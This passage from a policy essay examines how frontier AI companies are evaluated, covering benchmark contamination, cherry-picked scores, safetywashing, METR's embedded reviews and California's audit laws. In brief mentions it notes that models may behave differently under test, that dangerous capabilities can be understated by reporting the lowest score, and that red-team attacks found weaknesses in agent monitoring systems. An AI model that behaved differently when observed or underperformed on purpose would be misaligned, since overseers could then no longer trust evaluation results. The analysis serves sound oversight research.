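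Documents with nearly the same headings differed more than fourfold in their quality scores, and a customer or legislator who skimmed them would probably not notice. King and Lenox described this effect in the chemical industry, where a shared code hid the difference between careful and careless firms. Stelling and colleagues found that hardly any AI company had quantified the risk it would tolerate or named a capability that would make it pause development.

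The companies' frameworks seem to have converged on the parts that are easy to copy. They have the same chapters and cover the same weapons, while the commitments that could stop a profitable release remain vague or differ from company to company. But the ratings cover documents, and a company with a thin framework may still run careful tests. Specific promises also raise a company's rating, but SB 53 has made them legally riskier. According to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

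### Tests that models have already seen

For some time, SWE-bench Verified was the most quoted test of AI programming. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes automated checks. The problems and the human fixes are on the public internet, where AI companies collect training data.

In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a coding test it had helped create in 2024, had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that one of its earlier models often failed, and judged that at least 59 percent had faulty checks that rejected correct fixes.

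A leaked answer raises a model's score and a faulty check lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel out. Faulty checks affected about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84 percent. A higher score could reflect memorized answers rather than skill.

Leaked test questions don't help every model equally. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly a thousand new questions to match a popular set of grade school math problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new questions, but many of the most advanced models showed little difference.

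A company can also choose which result to show. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch.

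Publishing only the best of many results raises a score even if no version is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions get scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score will be about 20 points above the true level on average. A developer could also understate a model's dangerous skills by running a test several times and reporting only the lowest score.

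Some safety scores improve without any safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined several general tests into one capability score and compared it with models' results on safety tests. More capable models did worse on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, but scores on some well-known tests of truthfulness and ethics closely tracked capability. Arbel warns in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) that companies can therefore present progress in capability as progress in safety.

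Suppose a company's truthfulness score rises from 60 to 75 between two models, and the usual relationship between truthfulness and capability predicts 73 for the newer one. Safety work can then account for about 2 of the 15 points. A regulator that rewarded the whole rise would mostly be rewarding the company for building a more capable model.

Safety spending is also hard to tell apart from spending on general development. Arbel, who proposes tax credits for safety research, calls this the most serious objection to the idea. Companies may also break their spending promises. According to Arbel, OpenAI publicly committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to its safety team but later gave the team 1 to 2 percent.

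Models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, as Rost notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

### Keeping the questions secret

Unpublished questions are harder to leak, but someone has to pay for them. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems from Epoch AI and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch did not disclose this until OpenAI announced o3's score. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and Epoch later set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

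Most of the best models run only on their developers' servers, so even a tester without such a customer reveals its questions to the developer the first time it uses them. Contracts and special accounts can limit what the developer keeps, but the tester has to trust the developer to honour those limits.

Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. Anyone could inspect SWE-bench Verified, which made its faulty checks easier to spot. A test about biological weapons may have to stay secret, because the questions themselves could help someone make them. Outsiders then have to trust that the test is good, as banks complained they had to do with the Federal Reserve's stress test models.

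### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator with enough access can examine the decisions that a published score leaves out. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR says the non-public evidence for its review of a 2025 pilot report came from internal documents that Anthropic chose to share, as well as written answers and interviews. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding of low risk from automated research. Among other problems, the company had relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions.

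In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and said Anthropic would do so without waiting for the others. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun work on those terms. Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that six researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic likened the researchers to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

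Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes under the new terms. It can insist on removing information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. But two publications from that autumn show that the right to publish is only part of the matter:

| | Review of Anthropic's misalignment report, 20 October | Assessment of research speed, 5 November |
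|---|---|---|
| **What METR saw** | The internal version of the report | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, over eleven weeks |
| **Anthropic's rights** | Veto publication and redact anything | Redact any non-public information |
| **What Anthropic removed** | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had more power over the October review but removed nothing from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's feedback led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. The most likely explanation for the difference is that METR learned more sensitive information the second time. More access helps an evaluator make a better-informed judgement, but it can also mean that readers see less of the evidence.

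In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence they had to leave out. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger, but a company protecting commercial secrets would give the same reason. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

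The access also had limits. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had already persuaded four rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to give it access to their most capable internal models at the time. No law required them to. METR reported that, except where noted, it had not had to leave out anything important to its conclusions. The companies may have found it easier to open up when their main competitors were doing so too, but they also chose to join, and a pilot exercise probably put little burden on them.

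### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors, which gave the auditors a reason to be lenient. METR avoids the payment part of that problem. It took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

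Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to Gujarat's old system, because Anthropic will pay its evaluator directly. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore depends on Anthropic as both a client and a supplier.

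Anthropic acknowledged the problem, saying that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither existed yet. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also concedes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. A company willing to let someone else choose its evaluator would find that hard to arrange alone.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its own embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay does more damage here than in a report on a factory, because the company may have replaced the model by the time the findings appear.

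Non-financial ties can matter as much as money. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has authority inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it.

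The objection that METR lacks authority is hard to answer, because it can criticise a company but not fine it or stop a release. The objection that it lacks independence is weaker, because a captured evaluator would probably not have told the public that Anthropic's case for low risk was inadequate, or that the company had withheld the most informative evidence. Independent evaluators are also hard to find in practice, because the people who understand frontier models well enough to test them mostly know one another.

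Outside testers have also found faults that the companies had missed. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI with a similar result. Such findings help a company more than a certificate would, because its engineers can repair specific faults. Both companies had agreed to the tests, however.

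Giving evaluators access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A small organisation with employee-like access to several competing labs is an attractive target, so the companies have a legitimate reason to limit what it sees.

### California's audit measures

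California has begun to regulate AI auditors before requiring any audits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office describes them as the first US standards for independent audits of AI.

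SB 813 creates state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The criteria for approving them are due by May 2027, as Moses explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). A company audited by one can use the audit as evidence if someone later sues over harm from its AI, although the audit doesn't settle the case. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029, with standards for independence and reporting. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

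Approval may keep out the worst auditors. But a developer that volunteers for an audit will presumably still choose and pay the auditor, and the benefit in court gives it a reason to choose one who is likely to report favorably. Gujarat's regulator also certified its auditors, and false reports were still common.

On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order telling state agencies to implement the two laws faster. He also asked them to recommend, within two months, whether to require independent verification and embedded auditors, how to shut down dangerous models, and how to widen incident reporting. Anthropic announced the Accenture deal the same day. Firms sometimes make voluntary efforts to soften a coming law, but Anthropic had promised to embed evaluators before the order. OpenAI announced its assessors around the time the recommendations were due. By then a series of incidents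 with AI agents had put all the companies under pressure, so we can't tell from the dates which motive mattered most.

AB 1, which would toughen SB 53, would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign embedded evaluators to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, as well as before release. The earlier assessment would matter because a company can use a model to help build its successor for months before the public sees it.

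California's justice department and attorney general are formally co-sponsoring the bill, a step Mowshowitz describes as rare. Having the state assign evaluators would stop developers from choosing lenient ones, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. But the Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that assignment alone would have worked. Much of the problem would remain if developers paid their assigned evaluators directly or could remove whatever they considered confidential.

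The bill would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident and require a report within 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether SB 53 required a report of any incident in the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face. As long as reporting is largely voluntary, a company that looks for incidents and reports them will appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

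### Why AI is harder to check than a car or a loan

The EU could limit cars' carbon dioxide emissions because they are measured in a standard unit, and drivers' fuel records could show that the official figures were wrong. AI risk has no agreed unit, so nobody can convert a hacking score of 81 percent into the chance of a successful attack on a hospital, or add it to a biology score. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science is not yet developed enough to support the auditing people discuss. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests.

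Cotra's concern is a reason to publish more evidence, but audits can still be useful in the meantime. METR could criticize the staff survey without a unit of risk because it knew how surveys go wrong and was free to say that this one had.

Regulators can eventually check a bank's risk estimates against actual defaults. German banks put the default rate of their safest-looking borrowers at 0.06 percent, and over several years 0.53 percent defaulted. An AI developer's estimate of catastrophic risk may never be tested this way. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and the true chance is 1 in 100. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 99 percent if the developer were right and 90 percent if the true chance were 1 in 100, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that the developer was right. Smaller incidents could provide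 more data, but only if companies report them consistently.

AI tests also become obsolete quickly. Carmakers used Europe's old laboratory test for about two decades, whereas OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after 18 months. If legislators write a particular AI test into law, then by the first enforcement case models may be too capable for the test to be informative, or may have been trained on its answers. If legislators leave the choice of test to developers, as SB 53 does, developers regain the discretion that the law was meant to limit. A regulator could replace its tests every few months, but it would need staff who can write new ones as fast as models learn to pass them.

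The small number of firms makes some of this easier. Gujarat's researchers rechecked a random fifth of readings at a few hundred plants. A state could repeat every important test at the handful of companies that train frontier models, and place a full-time evaluator in each. But with so few companies, an evaluator who offends one of them loses a large part of the market. There are also too few companies for researchers to split them between the old system and a new one and expect the two groups to be alike.
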